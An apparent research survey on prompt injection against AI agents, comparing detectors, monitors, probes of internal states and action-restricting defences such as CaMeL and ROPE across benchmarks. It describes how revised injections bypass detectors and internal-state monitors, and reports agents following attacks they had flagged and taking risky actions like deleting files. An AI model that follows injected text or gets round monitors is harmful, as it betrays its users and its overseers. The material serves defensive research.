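On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate against an agent running on GPT-4o mini from 22% to 1% or less. The agent completed 71% of its ordinary tasks, down from 73%. These figures do not measure the detection rate, because the agent already resisted most of the attacks without a monitor. The monitor did about as well on AgentDojo when it read everything instead of tracing the action, but in a test with long computer code, tracing reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 10% to 3%.

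Wang, Zou and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write the rules. When the model derived them from 100 training examples and described only attacks, the agent completed 65% of its tasks. When half the rules described what was not an attack, the agent completed 71%, the same as with the human-written rules. A monitor apparently benefits from rules that describe normal material as well as attacks.

Each check took 8.2 seconds, so the researchers recommend running it only before risky actions, such as using credentials.

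In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) build the check into the assistant instead of adding a monitor. They trained four small models to list every instruction in their input and decide whether each one violates the system prompt before answering. On average, the trained models resisted 92.5% of attempts to divert them from their assigned behaviour. The training attacks ranged from requests on an entirely different subject to requests on a related topic in the same field, which are harder to recognise as out of place.

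### Fifteen detectors on unfamiliar material

The developers of these systems ran their own tests. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors released by others, but not PromptSleuth, AlignSentinel or AgentWatcher. Liu also tested two general-purpose models as judges. Each judge received the user's request and one tool output, and had to say whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

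Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Both come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first ran those calls without a model, which produced records and confirmations that were certain to be free of attacks. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled any output that had changed as injected. The third collection, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming questions with inserted instructions.

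Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the clean texts in a collection, then measured what share of the attacks it caught. The table shows six of the detectors and both judges:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
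| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen judge, told the request | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge, told the request | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

The judges caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the two agent collections, fewer than the best of the trained detectors, which were not given the request. This is weak evidence against using the request, because the judges were small models with seven or eight billion parameters and Liu tried only one prompt. The Llama judge's AgentDojo score is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because Liu chose each threshold on the same clean texts used for the test.

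The wording of the attacks probably explains part of the trained detectors' success. In AgentDojo, the attacker openly addresses the model and tells it to drop its earlier instructions. Prompt Guard 2 did far better on these attacks than the two versions of Prompt Guard did on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails, in which the sender only claimed authority they lacked.

Sheltron was the only trained detector that could also take the user's request as input. Adding the request lowered its detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%. At its ordinary threshold, its false-positive rate on clean τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it to compare text with the user's request. Simpler context did help Sheltron, whose false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled the text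 as a tool result instead of "other".

### Harmless requests that do not belong

Some of BIPIA's attacks ask the model to do a harmless task that has nothing to do with the user's request, like the poem about autumn. A detector that checked whether an instruction fitted the task should catch these easily. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but its training data included BIPIA material. The next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

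This suggests that most of these detectors respond to signs of an attack, such as hostile wording or a dangerous action, rather than to whether an instruction fits the task. The judges' results are harder to interpret. They were asked about any action or task that the user had not requested, which should have covered these cases. But they were also told to allow ordinary requests between people, and they may have classified a harmless request as one of those.

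An attacker can exploit the same weakness that makes a detector miss a harmless request to change what the user reads. The Qwen judge detected more than 60% of BIPIA's attacks on computer code but only 1% of those that altered how the assistant answered the user's own question.

### Why detectors fail on new benchmarks

A detector's rank on BIPIA was almost unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even between the two agent collections, the correlation was only 0.28. Liu attributes this to how closely each collection resembles a detector's training data.

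PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The main test used only attack strings absent from that data, but PIGuard had already learned from the same kinds of emails and programming questions, with attacks inserted in the same way. It therefore caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's.

τ-bench allowed a more precise test. Liu planted 62 attacks from another benchmark in the names of products that a simulated shop was selling. PIGuard had trained on 53 of these attacks, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the product records that contained a familiar attack and 55.8% of those that contained an unfamiliar one. Having seen the attack's words did not help when the surrounding text was new, although nine unfamiliar attacks are a small sample.

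Horizon-Labs came first on both agent collections. Liu searched the five most relevant sources of its training data and found no attack from any of the benchmarks. Those sources do contain other instructions planted in documents and tool responses, so the detector had already seen material in the same form. The fake hotel reviews caused a similar problem in lie detection.

Unfamiliar formats also cause false alarms. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the maximum score of 1.00. At its ordinary threshold, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs, and because most tasks involve several outputs, it would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. Removing the field names from the records in one AgentDojo test cut its false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection. Across the fifteen detectors, false-positive rates on clean agent outputs ranged from zero to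 93%. These rates were much more consistent between the two agent collections than detection rates were, so organisations can learn a good deal about a detector by running it on their own clean material.

### Web pages with and without an attack

A detector can also score well by learning that attacked pages come from different websites or cover different subjects. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by pairing each attacked page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection. Of its 38,675 pairs, 32,187 contain injections that a browser agent came across on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers left the injections unchanged and rewrote the private details around them.

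Each page exists as HTML (its code), two simplified text versions and a screenshot. The models had to say whether a page contained an injection without being told the user's task. The test therefore measures how well they recognise an instruction that is out of place on the page, not whether they can compare it with what the user wants.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest combined score for detection and precision among the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged 14.32% of clean HTML pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4.03% but missed more attacks. Both did worse overall than BrowseSafe-Guard, a 0.8-billion-parameter detector that Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 of the pairs. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages.

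The paper gives accuracy instead of detection rates for the HTML test, but half the test pages contain attacks, so the detection rate follows from the accuracy:

detection rate = 2 × accuracy − (1 − false-positive rate)

For GPT-6 Astra, this is 2 × 91.10% − 85.68%, or about 96.5%. BrowseSafe-Guard's rate is about 98% and Opus 5.5's is about 80%. The Opus 5.5 figure is slightly less exact because the model gave no valid answer for 4% to 5% of pages, mostly by refusing.

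In the balanced test, 87% of GPT-6 Astra's flags were correct. Attacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary browsing. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack and the same rates held, the detectors would do as follows on 100,000 pages:

| Detector | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Clean pages flagged (of 99,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14,306 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4,026 | 2.0% |
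| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1,349 | 6.8% |

Assuming one attack per 1,000 pages, about 14 of every 15 warnings would be false even with the best of the three. A stricter threshold lowers BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate to 0.83% with little loss of detection, so about 10% of its warnings would be correct. For half its warnings to be correct, a detector that caught 98% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. If attacks were rarer, a smaller share of warnings would be correct.

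BrowseSafe-Guard's lead may also shrink on other material, because its training and test pages came from the same collection. Its results already depend heavily on page format. On pages converted to Markdown, a simple text format, its false-positive rate was 7.40%, and its precision at the same base rate would be about 1.3%.

The detection rates may be overstated for every model. A page from a real website entered the collection only if an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases flagged it, and if it then received at least four of six votes from three large language models as containing an injection. The test would therefore exclude any attack that fitted its page well enough to escape these checks. Chen and colleagues also found that models sometimes follow attacks they have flagged, and that attacks succeed far more often after revision.

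### How people would do

None of these studies asked people to find the injections, so they do not show whether people or models are better at it. The closest human data come from NEST-Phish, which used invented workplace emails. If one in 1,000 emails were an attack and people performed at the same rates as in that study, 0.7% of their warnings would be correct, the same as for GPT-6 Astra. The match may be a coincidence, since the phishing emails were meant to deceive people and the injections were meant to steer software.

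BrowseSafe++ could support a direct comparison of people and models. Every pair comes with a user's task, and Chen and colleagues checked that each injection appears in the screenshot of the attacked page. People and a model could both judge the screenshots with and without the task. They might find many of the attacks easy to spot, because about a quarter of the injections share no language with the page around them. Most of these injections are in English on non-English pages.

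## Why do models follow instructions they can recognise as attacks?

A detection score measures how a model answers when asked whether a text contains an attack. The same model may behave differently when it encounters that text during a task. Chen and colleagues tested both situations by having fifteen models read each attacked page of BrowseSafe++ twice, in separate sessions.

In one session, the prompt made the model a security classifier whose only job was to label the page safe or malicious and explain why. In the other, the model was a browsing assistant with access to the user's accounts and tools for sending email and submitting forms. The prompt told it to complete the user's request without pausing for confirmation. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the assistant had followed the injected instruction.

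The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the other session. This percentage is a share of the failures, not of all attacks or of the attacks that models flagged. With 15 models and 9,175 attacked pages, there were at most 137,625 cases. Chen and colleagues left out refusals and unclear results, so the models followed the injection in 8% of the counted cases or somewhat more.

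The next table shows six of the models. The first column of figures applies the formula in the previous section to their accuracy and false-positive rates. Its values are approximate for Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max because those models gave no valid answer for some pages.

| Model | Attacks flagged when asked | Pages flagged and followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 19.74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 15.83% |
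| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93% | 6.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 2.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 1.97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 1.59% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both flagged almost every attack, but Sonnet 5 followed ten times as many of the attacks it had flagged as GPT-5.5 did. Llama 3.1 8B had the more ordinary problem of missing attacks. It flagged only about 16% of them, and on 18.95% of pages it followed an attack it had not flagged. Better detection would help Llama but would do little for Sonnet 5.

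A flag is not always good evidence that a model identified the attack. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each flagged about 21% of clean pages too, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 69%. The test also favours recognisable attacks, because it includes only pages that language models voted to include. On average, the fifteen models flagged roughly 78% of the attacks, so they were only slightly less likely to flag the attacks they followed than attacks in general. Pooling such different models could hide a stronger link between flagging an attack and resisting it within each model.

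"Followed" is also a broad category, because GPT-5.4 counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a tone that only the attacker had asked for. In another test by Chen and colleagues, only achieving the attacker's full goal counted, and the prompt told agents to treat web pages as external information. In that test, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of tasks and against GPT-5.5 in 0.49%.

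### Early signs of an attack, late control over the answer

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters for the gap between recognising an attack and resisting it. They told each model to act as a customer service agent and discuss only the company's products. They then sent it ordinary questions and messages telling it to ignore its instructions, either bluntly or inside a story. Because these attacks came in the user's message, they are closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection in the narrower sense.

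A language model represents text as lists of numbers, which it transforms through a series of layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the numbers at one layer. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, probes distinguished attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. But a probe can find information that the model never uses.

To see which layers affect the answer, Wen and colleagues ran the model on a prompt it would normally obey and, at one layer, replaced the numbers for the prompt's last token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. Up to layer 18, the swap had little effect. At layer 24, it turned about nine in ten compliant answers into refusals, while random numbers of the same size did much less. In the other models, too, the swap had no meaningful effect in roughly the first 40% of the layers and worked best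 in roughly the last third.

The first layer may register little more than suspicious wording, without recognising the attack. A detector that read this layer caught only 13% of attacks spelled with numbers in place of letters, while one that read layer 24 caught them all. The model also may not decide at layer 24 whether to obey, because most of the signal there arrives from earlier layers. The experiment therefore shows where researchers can change the outcome, but not where the model first decides it.

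The setting was also artificial. Wen and colleagues sorted answers into compliant and resistant by matching keywords, then had another model check the labels. Keywords work well when a model either refuses or abandons its role, but they would work less well for an agent that writes a normal summary and also forwards a private email. On two public collections with more varied attacks, the swap changed only 12% of compliant answers, and at most 21% when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering.

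In simulated agent tasks, probes still separated attacked tool results from clean ones perfectly, but no swap at a single token did better than random numbers. An agent's decision to comply may form over many generated words. The results from the five small models therefore show that detecting an attack and obeying it can be separate processes, but not where Sonnet 5 goes wrong when it browses the web.

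Some attacks may succeed partly because the model recognises them only weakly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared several ways of reading the internal state of two open models. A detector trained to notice injections scored 0.90 on attacks that failed against Qwen3.6 and 0.64 on attacks that succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5. Another detector, which measures how far attention shifts from the user's instruction to the untrusted text, scored 0.69 on the failed attacks and 0.95 on the successful ones. The second model showed the same pattern. However, the successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in wording or length.

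### Suspicion, pressure and the shared channel

The simplest explanation for the gap is that nobody asked the working model to be suspicious. On Levine's truth-default theory, people also take messages at face value until something prompts doubt. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, provide the most direct test. They examined 634 moments at which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection that a probe could detect, and had GPT-5.4 assess the model's written reasoning and next action:

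- In 30.9% of cases, the reasoning never considered the risk.
- In 47.0%, it recognised the risk, but the model did not defend itself effectively.
- In 22.1%, it recognised the risk and the model acted safely.

A lack of suspicion can therefore explain about 40% of the failures in this sample, which came from one small model in some of the hardest settings. In most of the other failures, the model wrote that something was wrong but carried on, much like the agents that noticed a pre-ticked box and left it ticked.

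Dong and colleagues also tried warning the models. These are the attack success rates for three of the six models they tested, with the warning in different places:

| Model | No warning | In the system prompt | Beside each tool result | In the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 38.8% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 26.3% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

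A warning worked better the closer it came to when the model acted. For the last column, the researchers wrote the opening sentences of the model's reasoning themselves. Those sentences raised suspicion and also told the model not to carry out any task found in the tool result and to return to the user's request. A general thought about safety in the same position lowered Qwen3-8B's rate only to 42.5%. The model apparently needed to be told both to look out for an attack and what to do about one.

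Even this sometimes failed. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly picked out a Paris restaurant for the user and never mentioned the attacker's request, but the model then sent the email the attacker wanted.

Pressure to finish the task may also matter, but none of these experiments isolates it. In BrowseSafe++, the browsing assistant was told not to pause, while the classifier was told to look for attacks and had no task to finish. The two setups differed in both suspicion and pressure, so the 74.15% figure does not separate their effects. A better test would give the assistant the same task with and without the instruction not to pause.

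Pressure alone would also be an odd reason to follow an injection, because the attacker's task usually takes the model away from the user's. Following it makes more sense if the model mistakes the injected instruction for a step in its own job. The BrowseSafe++ prompt may have encouraged that mistake by telling the assistant to work out every step the request needed.

The third explanation, which worries Schneier and Raghavan, is that a model receives trusted commands and untrusted text through one channel. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly injected text registered inside a model as the user's own words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this signal was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. They took the measurement before the model wrote anything, so it was not a by-product of the answer. The result is a correlation, but it fits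 the idea that a web page can gain the user's authority by sounding like the user.

The shared channel makes the mistake possible, but it cannot explain the whole gap, because a model uses the same channel to classify a page as to work on it. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 both read instructions and web pages as one sequence of tokens, yet they followed flagged attacks at very different rates. Prompts affect how often a model follows attacks, and training probably accounts for some of the difference between these two models. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Probes detected the attacks perfectly in both versions, but the share of attacks the model obeyed fell from 65% to 28%.

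### A monitor with only one job

If a model recognises more attacks when asked about them, a developer can use a second copy only to check for them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this on risky actions more broadly, such as deleting a user's files without checking whether they mattered. Every model recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when the 328 situations were described in general terms. The rate fell to between 60% and 88% when the models saw full records of what an agent had done. When the models had to act themselves, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

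Those figures exaggerate the gap. Every situation was dangerous, so a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would have passed the first two tests. The researchers also chose situations in which agents had already behaved badly.

The attempted remedy is better evidence. A second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action and sent risky ones back with criticism. The reviewer was given a general description of the situation, because the models judged those more accurately than detailed records. GPT-4o then behaved safely in 72.3% of cases, compared with 9.1% alone and 53.6% with safety instructions but no reviewer. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 71.6%, 8.5% and 26.8%. The reviewer was no more capable than the agent, so the improvement must have come from the separate role and the chance to try again. These models are old, and the dangers were mostly accidents rather than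 attacks.

False alarms limit how much a developer can use a model's ability to recognise attacks. Suppose Sonnet 5 reads 10,000 web pages, ten of which contain an injection, and a second copy of Sonnet 5 blocks every page it flags. At the BrowseSafe++ rates, the second copy would block about two injections that the first would otherwise have followed, along with nearly 2,100 clean pages.

A flag can trigger a milder response than blocking the page. Dong and colleagues used their probe to decide when to insert the warning into the model's reasoning, so a false alarm added a few sentences of reasoning but left the page available. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of its ordinary tasks with this method, compared with 54.3% when they inserted the warning at every step. The attack success rates were about the same, at 2.9% and 3.6% respectively.

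The monitor also processes the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text meant to fool both the monitor and the model. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector trained by Chen and colleagues, blocked 94.53% of the original attacked pages before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read them. When the attacker could revise each injection over as many as 64 attempts, the detector lowered the attack success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. Monitors that read a model's internal state can also be fooled. When Wen and colleagues added text designed to fool their layer 24 detector, its detection rate fell from 100% to 48% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

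A developer can reduce this exposure by showing the monitor only the user's request and the action the agent proposes. If the user asked for a restaurant recommendation and the agent planned to email a stranger, the monitor could detect the mismatch without seeing the web page. It would have more trouble with a refund or an invoice, where the action looks normal and the evidence of fraud may be in the withheld text.

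## What happens when attackers make their text fit the context?

If a monitor checks for incoherence, attackers have a reason to make their text coherent. Every contradiction or stray order they remove lowers the likelihood ratio of a warning, even if the monitor still detects incoherence as well as before. Tests on a fixed set of attacks cannot show this, because nobody revises the attacks that fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

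### Attacks revised after each failure

Chen and colleagues used injections from BrowseSafe++ to measure how much revision helps an attacker. They gave seven browser agents the same 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker first tried the injection already on the page and, if that failed, kept revising it for up to 64 attempts in all. It could not change the user's task or the rest of the page. An attack counted as successful if any attempt achieved the attacker's full goal. Some goals were only to change the answer the user received, while others were to change the state of an application, for example by sending a message or altering a file.

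| Agent's model | Original injections | Revised injections | Revised, state goals | Revised, answer goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
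| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

An agent's resistance to the original injections poorly predicted its resistance to revised ones. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections best, but revised ones succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. The original injections succeeded 0.59% of the time against both Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two models' rates for revised injections differed by almost 17 percentage points.

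These are success rates after up to 64 attempts, with feedback on the agent's response after each one. An attacker who posts one comment on a public page and never learns how the agent responded would do worse.

None of the seven agents in the table had a separate detector, so the figures do not measure how well revised text evades one. In the one test with a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard slowed the attacker down. After eight attempts, the success rate against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it, but after 64 attempts the difference was only about nine percentage points.

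Of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, 848 used pages that the detector had classified as clean. The detector also flagged 6.93% of pages without attacks, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. Users might also have missed the attacks, because the agent still completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 cases where the attacker changed an application's state.

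A much weaker attacker can also defeat a detector that scores perfectly on fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker had only six rounds of revision and learned how often each version succeeded, but nothing about the defence. With PIGuard removing suspicious sentences, AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded against any of five models, but revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against GPT-4o mini, 10.5% against DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. PIGuard contributed little to Haiku's low rate, since revised attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Haiku with no defence.

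PIGuard's perfect score on the fixed attacks seems to conflict with Liu's finding that it caught only 2.1% of attacks in AgentDojo. The difference probably comes from how the researchers used it. Liu set a threshold that flagged 1% of clean texts, while Ma and colleagues scored every sentence separately and evidently deleted much useful text. GPT-4o mini completed 66.7% of its ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 43.9% with it.

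### Phishing emails with the right details

People also find a deceptive message more convincing when it fits their work. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for details about their jobs and had GPT-4o write simulated phishing emails for each of them. Each person was meant to read eight emails in random order, two at each of four levels of detail. In 1,436 valid responses, they rated how convincing an email was and said whether they would open its link, investigate, delete it or report it.

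| Details available to the model | Convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The clearest difference is between the first and last rows. The odds of someone opening the link were 2.29 times as high with the most detail as with the least (95% CI 1.52 to 3.43). The two middle levels did not differ clearly from the lowest on this measure.

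People also reported fewer of the emails. At the lowest level, 37% of those who would not open the link chose to report the email, compared with 28% at the highest. Given the figures in the table, the share of all emails reported fell from about 25% to about 16%. A company would therefore get fewer warnings about the emails most likely to fool its staff.

The participants' explanations suggest that accuracy mattered more than the number of details. They mentioned how well an email fit their work 329 times, and two thirds of these comments said the fit made the email more convincing. Most of the others complained of details that were wrong or vague. One email told a participant to fetch some lesson plans, and the participant said, "I don't do lesson plans". An email could also match someone's job but arrive through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 counted it against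 the email, often because a real request would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams.

All the respondents knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and they reported what they would do rather than acting. The survey contained no genuine emails, so it cannot show whether the added details made people worse at telling real messages from fake ones. The effect also looks small compared with the results for agents, but nobody rewrote these emails after they failed.

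### What fitting in costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that an attacker can change a message's wording but not what it has to achieve. If an agent does only what seems to be part of its task, the harmful goal must also seem to be part of that task. For example, someone who plants text in a product review might get a false claim into the agent's summary, but would find it harder to make forwarding the user's files look like part of summarising reviews.

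The BrowseSafe++ results are consistent with this. Revised injections changed Sonnet 5's answer in 40.57% of the tasks where that was the goal, but changed an application's state in only 7.90% of the tasks that required it. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. Every BrowseSafe++ task has an expected answer, so an altered answer stays close to what the agent would have produced, while a sent message or a changed file may be a step the user didn't ask for.

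However, the study did not isolate coherence as the cause. Changing an application's state may take several correct actions, any of which can fail. Developers may also have trained their models to be more careful about actions than about words. The two kinds of goal were also tested with different pages and tasks. The gap nearly disappeared for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, perhaps because 64 attempts were enough to achieve almost any goal. A better test would keep the harmful action the same, such as sending an email, and vary only whether the user's task called for that kind of action.

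Ma and colleagues came closer to such a test by sorting AgentDojo's tasks according to how much the user had left open. Against GPT-4o mini protected by PIGuard, revised attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request gave every detail, such as changing an address to one stated in the request. They succeeded in 31.1% when the request named the action but left its details to a document, such as paying the bill in a particular file, and in 54.2% when it told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list.

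When a user leaves more of a task open, a wider range of harmful goals can pass as part of it. However, the last figure comes from only 24 cases built on four requests, and one of the three task groups in a second benchmark did not show the pattern.

Text that passes a detector may be worse at directing the agent. When Ma and colleagues told the attacker how PIGuard had scored its attempts and why they had failed, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and so wrote text that directed the agent less effectively. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) suspect a similar trade-off in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, based on a small test of Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use. Attacks written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time,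 against 4.2% for standard ones. Both differences are small, and a better attacker might avoid the trade-off.

Attackers also have to find accurate information about their targets. Participants in Francia and colleagues' study noticed wrong details, so an attacker who guesses at a target's job risks exposing the fraud. Fitting the context is easiest when the attacker wants something the recipient does every day. An accounts clerk already pays invoices, so a fraudster needs only a plausible invoice and a new account number.

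### Checking a claim through another channel

The clerk can handle that invoice without judging whether the email looks suspicious. If the company's rule is to phone the supplier on a number from its own records whenever bank details change, the fraudster cannot prevent the call by writing a better email. Strategic Use of Evidence works for a similar reason, since the interviewer has information that the suspect does not control.

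An email assistant could apply the same rule to the travel refund by checking the department's own records for the approval instead of relying on the email.

Checking takes time for both the caller and the person who answers, and most calls will only confirm that the change was genuine. Companies can save time by checking only changes that could lead to a large loss. The check fails if the attacker also controls the second channel, or if the person who answers confirms the change without looking into it.

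Direct evidence is limited. Francia and colleagues advise employees to verify requests through portals or contacts they already know, but did not test this advice. About half of the participants who would not open a link chose to investigate, but the survey did not record how they would do so. The Salina employee also investigated, by questioning the caller.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

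Software can also prevent untrusted text from starting an action, even if no one recognises the text as an attack. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model writes a program that sets out the steps and tools for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot influence which steps the program takes.

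Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file. The planning model writes a program that opens the file, finds the account number and the amount, and makes the payment. The quarantined model reads the bill and fills in those two values. If the file also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the program doesn't forward it, because it has no step for doing so.

A false account number is harder to stop because the program needs an account number to make the payment. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before using a tool. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested these checks against attacks disguised as ordinary data. Separating the two models lowered the attack success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%, and adding the normal policies lowered it only slightly further, to 23.1%. A strict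 version, which also tracks untrusted data that influences the program indirectly, stopped every attack. But genuine bills also contain account numbers, so a policy that blocked any number taken from a file would block legitimate payments too.

Ma and colleagues compared several defences against revised attacks on GPT-4o mini. Progent limits the agent to tools that suit the user's request. ROPE, which some of the same researchers built, blocks a sensitive action if a key detail, such as the payee, came from untrusted text. The last column shows results on AgentDyn, which has 60 open-ended tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands.

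| Defence | Revised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Open-ended tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| ROPE | 4.4% | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% |

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks with any model tested. CaMeL writes its program before reading anything, but these tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, which only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDyn, but that shows little about its security because it completed no tasks.

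How much CaMeL hinders ordinary work also varies greatly with the model and the test. According to its developers' figures, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens with it. Across the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 25 to 51 percentage points. Revised attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, but part of this strong protection may come from tasks that stalled early. *MetaPI* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL, but notes that many runs never reached the text containing the attack.

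CaMeL is not designed to protect the content of an answer, so a planted claim can still distort a summary. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such harms will grow as people act on more text written by agents. In BrowseSafe++, attackers succeeded most often when their goal was this kind of distortion. CaMeL's developers also showed that private information could leak from it indirectly.

ROPE has the best balance in the table, although its developers helped run the comparison. The results still support restricting actions rather than filtering text, because all three systems that restrict actions let through far fewer revised attacks than PIGuard.

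### Asking a person before irreversible actions

In some tasks, untrusted text has to influence a model's decisions. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to a calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, which makes most sense for irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting files.

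Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests will tire of them, and that each request gives the attacker a chance to deceive someone, but they don't measure either effect. The tests of agents don't measure them either, and some remove approval altogether. A test that scores agents by the tasks they complete can count a sensible question as a failure. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask completed far fewer tasks.

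The best available evidence is the experiment in which people supervised OpenAI's Operator on websites with dark patterns. They avoided more of the patterns than people working alone, but requiring their approval gave little protection when the harmful step looked normal. A fraudulent invoice would look normal too, and the person asked to approve it would read the same convincing text that had misled the agent.

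A request for approval could instead give the person information from outside that text. For example, it could say that the account number comes from today's email and differs from the one on the supplier's previous invoices, and show the supplier's phone number from the company's records. The person could then call the supplier before approving the payment. This would combine all three defences but also require the work of all three, so a company would probably want to use it only for payments large enough to justify a phone call.
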